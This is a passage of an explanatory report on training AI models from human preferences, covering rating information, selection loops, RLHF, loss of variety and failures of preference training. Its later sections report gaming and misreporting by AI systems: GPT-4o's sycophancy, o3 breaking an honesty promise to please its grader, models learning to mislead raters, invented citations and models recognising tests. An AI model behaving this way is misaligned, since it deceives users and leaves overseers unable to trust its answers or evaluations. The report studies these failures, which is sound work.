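A preference rating adds the rater's judgement, which can draw on things the model never learned, such as whether an explanation made sense to a beginner or whether a joke was funny. The inequality that Li and colleagues used for verifiers implies that a model can learn from ratings only to the extent that its training data don't already determine how people will choose.

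### The ways people choose

Developers ask for some of these judgements directly, by paying people to compare answers or, as Lambert describes, by putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a chatbot's replies. Clicking a button takes less effort than comparing two answers, but the result is harder to interpret, because a thumbs-down may mean that the answer was poor or that the user is hard to please. In a comparison, the same person judges both answers, so a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same answer.

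People also choose outputs without meaning to rate them. A programmer accepts one code suggestion and ignores the next. An editor keeps most of a generated paragraph and rewrites the last sentence. A blogger asks a chatbot for three drafts and publishes one, and a crawler later collects only that draft.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the public image dataset JourneyDB as an example of data selected by users' preferences. Midjourney produces four images for each request, and users can ask for a larger version of their favourite. JourneyDB includes only these enlarged images. Users' choices therefore influence any model trained on the dataset, even though it leaves out the images they turned down.

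Nobody knows how much of the AI-written text on the web people selected in a similar way. If a company publishes thousands of generated articles without reading or choosing among them, its pages contain no more human judgement than raw model output.

### How many bits a choice carries

A comparison of two answers has two possible results, so it carries at most 1 bit of information. A choice among four images carries at most 2 bits. A choice reaches these limits only if every option is equally likely to be the best and the person always chooses correctly.

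Mistakes reduce the information a great deal. Suppose the two answers are equally likely to be better, and the rater is right with probability a. The comparison then carries

1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) bits

A rater who is right 75% of the time provides about 0.19 bits of information per comparison. At 90% the figure is 0.53 bits, and at 60% it is 0.03.

A page of text contains far more information than a preference comparison. Models in Roberts and colleagues' experiments needed about 0.8 bits per byte to predict English web pages, so a page of 3,000 bytes holds about 2,400 bits. Matching that would take nearly 13,000 comparisons at 0.19 bits each.

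A rating adds even less information when the developer can predict it. If earlier ratings already make it 90% likely that the first answer is better, a rating from someone who is right 75% of the time adds only 0.07 bits. Developers can therefore learn more from each rating by choosing pairs where they are unsure which answer is better.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a model of 9 billion parameters write 16 answers to each request. Each of the reward model's 100 alternative final layers scored the answers, and the researchers asked for a comparison of the two answers on which the layers disagreed most. One request was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have given the reward model almost no new information, so the method selected "positive"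 and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the model did as well as one trained with ordinary RLHF on 200,000. Some of the gain came from another change. The new method updated both the language model and its reward model after every 64 comparisons, while the ordinary method collected all its comparisons on the original model's answers. The choices also came from a larger reward model that imitated human raters but followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which real people don't do. The team expects a 1,000-fold saving at one million comparisons, based on extrapolation.

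A comparison also leaves out how much better the chosen answer is, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. Suppose six raters slightly prefer a blunt answer and four find it offensive. The blunt answer wins six votes to four, although it might lose if the raters gave scores. A slider can record the strength of a preference, but developers then have to allow for people using it differently.

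Written comments and edits can carry much more than 1 bit. If an editor replaces ten tokens with others that the model gave a probability of 1/8 each, the new tokens carry 30 bits. Some of those bits will reflect the editor's habits and be of little use to anyone else.

### Why so few bits can change a model

If a model can already answer in 16 different styles, 4 bits are enough to specify the one people prefer. Learning to write in those styles took trillions of tokens, but the ratings don't have to supply that knowledge again.

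In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much information it takes to bring out an ability in a pretrained model. They looked for the shortest program that reaches a given score using the model. The program can contain a prompt, some training examples or changes to the model's weights, all in compressed form. Without such a program, the three models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the largest model's score to 72.2%.

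At 0.19 bits each, about 23,000 comparisons carry the same amount of information. They wouldn't necessarily produce the same improvement, because the researchers searched for good programs using much larger datasets and counted only the length of the result, while raters can't choose which bits they supply. The last improvements can also require far more information. The smallest model needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score.

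Reinforcement learning provides similar evidence. In an experiment in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. If each attempt yields 1 bit, for right or wrong, the run supplies about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Training a LoRA adapter with only 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters, as one would expect if the model had little new information to store. The feedback came from checking answers rather than from people, but a preference rating also supplies about 1 bit.

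*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author calls speculative, suggests that these bits achieve so much because they all concern the goal. Next-token prediction provides information about every word, but most words hardly affect whether an answer succeeds. The essay also argues that a few bits are enough only if the model is already close to the desired behaviour, so nobody could teach a model English from scratch through ratings.

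A model can also acquire an ability through practice. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips. A person made these choices in less than an hour. The robot began with random movements and practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. It learned how to perform a backflip through this practice, with the human choices defining what counted as one.

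Training on human ratings can lead a model to write outputs that people prefer to the human examples it learned from. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those from a 12-billion-parameter model trained only on examples, and also to the original summaries written by people. Length explains part of this preference, since the raters tended to favour longer summaries and the model learned to write them.

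### What repeated selection does

Developers usually train a reward model on ratings, but they can also train the next language or image model directly on the outputs people picked. Ferbach and colleagues worked out what happens when they do this repeatedly. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model produces K outputs.
2. A person picks one. The probability of picking output x is e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r for all K outputs, where r is the reward. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options.
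3. The next model trains only on the picked outputs.

Let p(x) be the probability that the current model produces x. If the next model learns the distribution of picked outputs exactly, then

new p(x) = p(x) × the average of K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + S)

where S is the sum of e^r for the other K − 1 outputs, and the average covers all the sets of competitors that x might face. When K is large, x makes up a negligible part of the denominator, and S is close to K × M, where M is the average of e^r over everything the model produces. K then cancels, which leaves

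new p(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / M

One round therefore multiplies each output's probability by e^r, then divides by M so that the probabilities add up to 1. After t rounds, each probability is proportional to its starting value times e^(t × r).

Suppose a model has three possible outputs, with shares of 50%, 40% and 10%. The first round multiplies these shares by 1, 1.649 and 2.718, which gives 0.500, 0.659 and 0.272. Dividing each result by their total, 1.431, gives the new shares.

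| Output | Reward | Start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 35% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| B | 0.5 | 40% | 46% | 24% | 3% |
| C | 1 | 10% | 19% | 73% | 97% |

B gains at first because people like it better than the average output. It loses later because C has become common and raised the average.

The shares change more slowly when people choose among fewer candidates. After one round, they are 43%, 44% and 13% if people choose between two outputs, and 39%, 45% and 16% if they choose among four. With K candidates, no output's share can grow more than K-fold in one round. The gain also depends on how much the rewards vary, and it is zero if people like all the outputs equally.

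### Why this matches RLHF

Without RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting point, the best strategy would be to produce only the output with the highest reward. With it, each output has a net score of

r(x) − β × ln(p(x)/p₀(x))

where p₀ is the starting distribution and β sets the strength of the penalty. An output that becomes rarer earns a bonus instead.

At the optimum, all outputs have the same net score. If C's were higher than A's, the model could do better by producing C more often and A less often. That would lower C's net score and raise A's until they were equal. Solving for p(x) shows that it is proportional to

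p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β)

This is the result of t rounds of selection with β = 1/t, so five rounds give the same result as RLHF with β = 0.2. After five rounds in the example, C's share has grown 7.3-fold, so its penalty is 0.2 × ln 7.3, or 0.40, and its net score is 0.60. A has no reward, but its share has fallen to a twentieth of the original, so its bonus is 0.60. B's net score is also 0.60.

In RLHF, developers can fix the strength of the penalty, β, but in a selection loop every further round has the effect of weakening the penalty. If each generation of image models trains on the pictures that users liked best from the previous one, the models will keep moving towards those users' tastes even if no developer intends it.

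### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that everyone chooses according to the same fixed reward. It also assumes that each new model exactly reproduces the distribution of the selected outputs, which rules out the sampling errors behind ordinary model collapse. The match with RLHF holds only when people choose from many candidates, but they seldom compare more than a few.

Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the loop eventually produces only the outputs with the highest reward, provided that the reward has an upper limit and the first model gives those outputs some probability. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, their relative proportions stay the same as in the first model.

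Selection can't create an output that the model never produces, because multiplying a probability of zero by e^r still gives zero. In practice, very rare outputs are nearly as hard to select. If the model produces a brilliant design once in a million attempts, a round of 50,000 samples has only about a 5% chance of including it, so people probably won't get the chance to choose it.

The theorem treats outputs as separate items, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on one good answer can therefore change how the network answers other questions. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that reinforcement learning improved both the average attempt of its Composer 2 model and the best of several attempts. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems.

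However, the model may already have been able to produce these solutions, but too rarely for them to appear. A solution with a 0.1% chance per attempt appears in about 1% of sets of ten attempts. If training raises that chance to 10%, the solution appears in about 65% of sets. Cursor also trained this model in simulated sessions, so the result doesn't directly concern human choices.

### Keeping some original data

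Reference data limits how far selection can move a model. If half of each training set in the three-output example comes from the original distribution and half from selected outputs, the shares settle at 35.5%, 39.0% and 25.5%. C becomes much more common but does not displace the others.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that training on such a mixture still raises the reward above its starting level. They also proved that the drift is limited when the share of selected data is small enough. For example, if people choose between pairs and selected outputs make up a third of the data, no output can ever become more than twice as likely as it was in the reference data.

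Their experiments used programs instead of people to make the choices. In one, an image generator learned from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images, and a program compared candidates and selected 2,500 to keep. When the program scored images by the probability that they showed an airplane, the generator was producing almost only airplanes within ten rounds.

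A second reward measured how confident an image classifier was about what each picture showed. It didn't explicitly favour any subject, but some subjects still crowded out others because the classifier recognised them more confidently. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the subjects stayed roughly balanced and the average reward rose before levelling off. These results support the mathematics of selection but can't show how real people would choose.

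### Learning from product users

Some companies now train on real users' choices within hours. Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turns the responses into rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

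0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The method needs responses to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor releases an updated version, collects responses to it and is ready for the next training step within two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Users' choices mainly taught the model when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but doesn't show that it learned to write better code.

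Cursor uses a similar process for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. It turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards and produces a new version of the model every five hours. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real time RL*, this made users keep the model's edits 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The model also found ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work.

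Developers can also use people's choices to select whole models. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the editing suggestions in its Copilot assistant, then tests the most promising ones on a small share of real requests. Choosing one of 32 candidates adds at most 5 bits of information, no matter how many users' responses go into the decision.

### What users write when an answer is wrong

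A follow-up message can reveal more than a click. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and complains when the model adds a short explanation to its "yes". The training method calculates the probability of each token in the original answer twice, once with the complaint included and once without it. If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "yes" from 60% to 1%, training makes that comma less likely. The probability of "yes" can stay the same, so the model learns which part of the answer was wrong.

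Evidence on the value of such messages is mixed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the messages' content improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Some messages also reflect only one person's needs. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe could still suit other people. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a model sorted feedback from real conversations and judged that only 48% of it would apply to all users with the same question.

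Don-Yehiya and colleagues then tested whether feedback helps models repair answers. They planted errors in good answers to difficult requests, for example by changing a command that deletes inactive accounts so that it deletes every account. They also used real conversations in which users had complained. The table shows how often a revised answer fixed the problem.

| Model and data | Without feedback | With feedback |
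|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations, because the model that judged whether each revision had fixed the problem agreed more closely with human checkers on planted errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, versus 0.24 for real conversations). The experiment also tested only the revision of a single answer, so it doesn't show how much a model would improve from training on the feedback.

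Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that earlier studies underrated feedback because AI judges overlooked the problems it fixed. Among cases from the real conversations where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

The large model showed a similar pattern with errors it could fix only with feedback. When it judged pairs of the small model's revisions in which only one had removed the planted error, it chose correctly 72.2% of the time for these errors, compared with 87.7% for errors it could also fix without feedback.

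## When does training on human preferences go wrong?

A small amount of human feedback can change a model a lot, so a consistent flaw in the feedback can too. Released models have flattered their users and repeated the same few ideas, and human ratings seem to be a partial cause of both. Other failures, such as models undermining one another's training, have so far appeared only in mathematical models and laboratory experiments.

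### How a single taste removes variety

When everyone chooses by the same fixed reward r, the selection loop that Ferbach and colleagues analysed ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward. Each round raises the average of e^r by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (highest possible e^r)

where K is the number of candidates people choose from. The average can't rise above the highest possible value, so the gains must shrink to zero, and the variance must shrink with them.

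Keeping old data in the training set prevents ordinary model collapse in many settings, but it doesn't cancel out the effect of biased sample selection. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated a filter that favoured samples resembling its own reference data. The filter reduced the smallest group's share even when all earlier data stayed in the training set. When each generation's data replaced the previous generation's, the smallest group disappeared in runs with 100 or 300 samples.

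### Can two tastes coexist?

Real users disagree, which can protect variety. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied a loop with two groups of users. Each selection follows the first group's reward, r₁, with probability q and the second group's reward, r₂, the rest of the time. With many candidates, the selection rule from the previous section becomes

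new p(x) = p(x) × [q × e^r₁(x)/M₁ + (1 − q) × e^r₂(x)/M₂]

where M₁ and M₂ are the averages of e^r₁ and e^r₂ over the model's current outputs. These averages help rare favourites to survive. If the outputs that the second group likes become scarce, M₂ falls, and each selection by that group then increases their share by a larger factor.

Falahati and colleagues proved that both groups' favourites survive under these conditions:

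- The groups' favourites don't overlap, and the first model produces some of each.
- All other outputs lose share in every round.
- Each group likes its own favourites much better than the other group's, and neither group makes too few of the selections.

The last condition matters most when tastes are similar. Suppose there are only two outputs, and each group gives its favourite a reward 1 or 3 points higher than the other output. Solving the formula for shares that no longer change gives the following results.

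| Selections made by group 1 | Final share of its favourite, 1-point gap | Final share of its favourite, 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 72% | 61% |
| 70% | 93% | 72% |
| 80% | 100% | 83% |

With a 3-point gap, people pick their own group's favourite 95% of the time, and the final shares are close to the shares of selections. With a 1-point gap, they pick it only 73% of the time, and a group that makes less than 27% of the selections loses its favourite altogether.

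The condition about other outputs rules out attractive compromises. If the groups are equally active and the gap is 3 points, a third output that earns 2.5 points from both groups would eventually displace both favourites, and the model would produce only that output, which is nobody's first choice.

As the gap widens, the final shares approach q and 1 − q. Falahati and colleagues show that this is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, an idea from economics about how to divide a benefit. Let s be the share of group 1's favourites. Compared with getting only the other group's favourites, group 1's gain is proportional to s and group 2's to 1 − s. The solution maximises s^q × (1 − s)^(1 − q), which is highest when s = q. This division can be unfair because the weights depend on how often each group rates. If one of two equally large groups rates ten times as often as the other, its favourites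 get about ten times the share.

To test the theory, the researchers trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in Ferbach's experiments, and again used a classifier in place of people. With one preference, the images had hardly more variety than images of a single subject. Two equally frequent preferences gave as much variety as three equally common subjects, and five gave as much as 5.4 such subjects. The images also became more realistic as the number of preferences increased.

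But when 30% of the selections followed one of two preferences, the variety was no greater than with a single preference. This could be due to a small gap in reward, as in the table, or to training errors. In a text experiment, GPT-2 learned from selections that favoured two different answer lengths. Its answers stayed more varied in length when those two lengths were further apart.

### Raters like familiar text

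Raters can also narrow a model's output by sharing a bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that feels familiar, and that this preference survives even if the reward model predicts ratings perfectly. They write the reward as

r(x) = true quality + α × ln p₀(x)

where p₀(x) is the probability that a base model gives to the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical it is.

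The estimate of α comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. The raters weren't necessarily wrong, because familiar wording can be easier to understand, and clarity is part of being helpful.

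Whatever the reason for the preference, it reduces variety. With this reward, the best distribution under RLHF is proportional to

p₀(x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α equals β, the exponent on p₀ is 2 and the shares become 66%, 24% and 11%. If α is four times β, they become 92%, 7% and 1%. A slight preference for the familiar is enough to settle the matter when nothing else separates the answers.

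Zhang's team also found a remedy that needs no further training: a user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. When asked to name a US state, models mostly answered California or Texas, but the probabilities they gave for a list of states were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text. Much of the variety was therefore still in the models, although users who ask for a single answer don't see it.

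Preference ratings aren't the only cause of repetitive output. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which variety survived supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that other models lose most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning, and it notes that some models are more varied than the data they should imitate. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also reports that researchers traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in the post-training data.

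### Biases that more raters don't remove

Collecting more ratings does not remove a bias that most raters share. *BA-DPO* (2026) tested this with MultiPref, a public dataset in which four people from a pool of 227 judged each pair of answers, and with a second dataset in which the researchers had planted biases of known size. In MultiPref's real ratings, they looked at biases about length and formatting. DPO picked up the raters' shared bias in every setting and every model tested.

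Their remedy estimates the bias and adjusts the training for it. This removed most of the effect without moving the model further from its starting point than ordinary DPO does. Length is easy to count, but a developer can't use this method to correct for a bias that nobody has noticed.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a 2024 analysis of ratings collected by Anthropic, in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model to score well on such ratings sometimes made it less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which a bias in the ratings leads to sycophancy, the tendency to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth.

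### Flattery in GPT-4o

The best-documented case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users used in early 2025. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon noticed excessive praise. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and started restoring the previous version on 28 April.

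The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main reward and 2 points higher on user ratings. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the main reward's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and training then encourages flattery.

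OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The new model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But the user trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it was likely to share the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

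In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials go well. The episode is strong evidence that a deployed model can become sycophantic despite good ratings, but weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment.

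### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model also makes its own errors, and training can exploit them. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured what happens when training goes on too long. Measuring true quality would have required a very large number of human ratings, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised language models to score highly on the smaller ones.

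The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true reward roughly followed

true reward = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, so it measures how far the output has moved. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell.

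Developers can respond by stopping training early, penalising drift from the original model, or collecting new ratings on the model's current answers, as in the Google DeepMind method from the previous section. None of these makes the reward model correct, but new ratings can reveal errors that didn't show up in earlier answers.

### Models that learn to please their grader

A capable model can learn what its grader rewards and aim for that directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. Ordinary tests can't reliably detect it, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows their intentions.

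The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs about the grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, and fine-tuned two copies of each model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents had to describe both the grader and the leaders, because a model that learns only about the grader's preference may attribute the same preference to its users and developers.

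Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a programming task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
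| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behaviour depended far more on the grader's supposed preference. The researchers saw a similar trend in the average of 14 programming tests that involved harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. In another experiment, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

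These results concern automatic graders for programming tasks, not human raters, but the problem could arise with any source of reward, including a reward model trained on human ratings. The o3 versions were not the released model. The documents may have drawn attention to honesty in general, since both copies of the earlier version broke the promise much less often after the fine-tuning.

Reward-seeking is hard to remove by training. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets the full reward, so the reward provides no signal for correcting this behaviour. Højmark and colleagues recommend tracking reward-seeking throughout training, although some models recognised simpler tests for it and changed their answers to suit the tests.

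### Raters who can be misled

Some answers are too difficult for raters to judge in the time they have. A model can then improve its ratings by becoming more persuasive instead of more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on question answering and programming. Its main result, as summarised in *The Policy Cliff* (2025), was that after RLHF, performance as human evaluators perceived it rose by 9.4 points, while true performance fell by 1.8.

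*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) also tested a perfect reward, which a model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. When answering questions, the model had no incentive to explain itself well, so evaluators often marked correct answers as "unsure". Reinforcement learning had fewer side effects with this accurate reward, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading answers.

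More persuasive errors also make selection less useful. In the earlier example of 1,000 checked answers, the verifier kept 180 correct ones and only 80 of the 800 wrong ones. If the model learns to write wrong answers so convincing that 60% of them pass, the verifier keeps 480 wrong ones. Only 27% of the remaining answers are then correct, compared with 20% before selection.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with the highest satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a test about advising shoppers, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unsupported claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression.

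*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applies the idea to invented references. Unless someone looks up the sources, an answer that only looks well sourced gets the same rating as one that is, and companies that collect ratings usually skip the checking because it is expensive. The paper also notes that in the 2024 study, an automatic detector trained to spot deliberately misleading answers didn't work on the ones that had emerged from RLHF.

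When an answer can be checked independently, such as by running the code or opening the cited page, developers can show raters the result before they choose. AI judges might help with questions that have no such check, but that depends on the errors they make themselves, which the next section covers.

### When models learn from each other's users

The theory of selection so far concerns one model that learns from its own output. On the web, a model also learns from text and images that other companies' users have selected. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) proved in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* that more human selection for one model in such a system can make that model worse by its own users' standards.

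One way this can happen is through a side effect that grows as it passes between models. Suppose people select captions that are 1 point clearer than usual but 1 point less detailed. The captions train an image model, whose simpler pictures then influence the next caption model. Half of any loss of detail comes back to the caption model, and each lost point of detail also costs it 0.8 points of clarity in the next round. Then

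new detail = −1 + 0.5 × old detail

new clarity = 1 + 0.8 × old detail

Clarity is 1 point above its starting level after the first round, 0.2 above after the second and 0.2 below after the third. It settles 0.6 below, even though people selected clearer captions every time. The paper's own numerical example has the same reversal, but the feedback in that example is so strong that repeated training would drive the models away from the stable point.

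The researchers tested the theory with two image generators trained on CIFAR-10. A program that measured colour stood in for the users, who preferred warm colours for one model and cool colours for the other. Each model initially trained on 8,000 images per round, half real and half selected. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images to the warm model's data, which raised the selected share from 50% to 60%.

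The extra selection made the warm model's output warmer when at most 30% of its synthetic images came from the cool model, but less warm in a setting where the share was higher. When all of the cool model's selected images came from the warm model, more selection for the warm model tended to reduce the cool model's reward.

Conflicting tastes probably explain most of this result, because some of the extra images reflected what the other model's users liked. A test with two small language models produced no such reversal. One model summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts. Each trained only on data from the other, and their scores on their own tasks hardly changed.

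Real data limits the damage. The researchers proved that if both models use enough of it, the system settles at a single stable point, and the difference from training on real data alone grows at most in proportion to the synthetic share. The proof assumes a simpler kind of loss than neural networks have. Nobody has shown that selection for one commercial model has made another worse. A developer can reduce the risk by recording whose users selected each piece of training data, but this is rarely possible for material from the web.

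### When models change what people like

All these theories treat people's tastes as fixed, but people may come to like what they see often. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, describe this with two equations. With many candidates, the model changes according to

new p(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × p(x) × e^(τ × r(x)) / M

The first part comes from reference data, such as real photographs, with distribution p_ref. The second comes from outputs that people selected, which make up a share η of the training data. The constant τ measures how strongly people's choices follow their tastes, and M is the average of e^(τ × r) over the model's outputs.

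People's tastes then change according to

new w = (1 − δ) × w + δ × (average features of the new model's outputs)

Here w is a list of numbers for how much people like each feature, such as airplanes or cats, and r(x) measures how well an output's features match w. The constant δ sets how quickly people's tastes shift toward what the model produces.

Suppose a model produces airplanes and cats equally often, and people's liking is 0.60 for airplanes and 0.50 for cats. With τ = 5 and no reference data, the airplane share rises to 62% after one round. If δ is 0.01, the gap in liking grows from 0.100 to 0.101. The model changes faster than people do, but each change reinforces the other.

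Without reference data, any output that starts far enough ahead can become the only one the model produces, with people's tastes matching it completely, so the result can depend on the starting point. However, the proof requires a large lead. For subjects with nothing in common, it requires that output to make up more than 87.5% of what the model produces at the start, and people's tastes to be close to it already.

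The image experiment went beyond these conditions. At first, about 10% of the model's images showed airplanes, and the simulated users liked only airplanes. After 20 rounds, more than 95% of the images showed airplanes. When the users started out liking cats, cats came to dominate instead. Fixed tastes would have had much the same effect, because with δ at 0.01, tastes could move less than a fifth of the way towards the model's output in 20 rounds. The experiment shows that early preferences can decide the outcome, but it provides little evidence about the effect of changing tastes.

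Wei and colleagues proved that, with enough reference data, the model and the users' tastes settle at the same point wherever they start. At the τ used in the experiment, the proof applies only when selected data makes up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data. The experiment used 10%, and the mix of subjects stayed close to even whether users first liked airplanes or cats. This is expected, because the other 90% of the training data came evenly from ten subjects, so each subject had to make up between 9% and 19% of the total.

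The researchers also report that tests with GPT-2 on news articles about four topics supported the theory. They ran each setting in the main image experiments once, and separate repeated runs gave consistent results.

There is a more practical guarantee when people's tastes differ but don't change. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that the loop has a single stable outcome if reference data makes up more than 1 − 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of outputs people choose among. That threshold is half for two outputs and three-quarters for four. Without reference data, a tiny change in preferences can change the result completely. Two equally popular outputs can coexist indefinitely, but if one becomes slightly more popular, it eventually takes over.

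Developers can use less reference data if they choose it well. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of a model's images, even though users initially liked airplanes. When an even mix of real photographs made up half of the training data, all four subjects fell short, at 5.9% to 7.7%. When the researchers designed the mix to protect these subjects, all four passed 8%, although real photographs made up only a third of the data. The designed mix cost about 7% more because the researchers assumed that photographs of the protected subjects were more expensive to collect.

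There is some evidence that real tastes shift in this way. Wei and colleagues cite experiments in which biased AI writing assistants changed users' opinions on the subject they were writing about. This supports the half of the loop in which models change people's preferences. For the other half, later models would have to learn from the changed choices, and Wei and colleagues' own experiments used a formula to generate the choices instead of asking people.

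## How scarce is human feedback, and can AI judges replace it?

Researchers who study preference training often use a formula or another model in place of human raters, partly because human ratings are expensive. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Yet companies that sell human judgement have grown quickly in 2026.

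### Who rates, and what they earn

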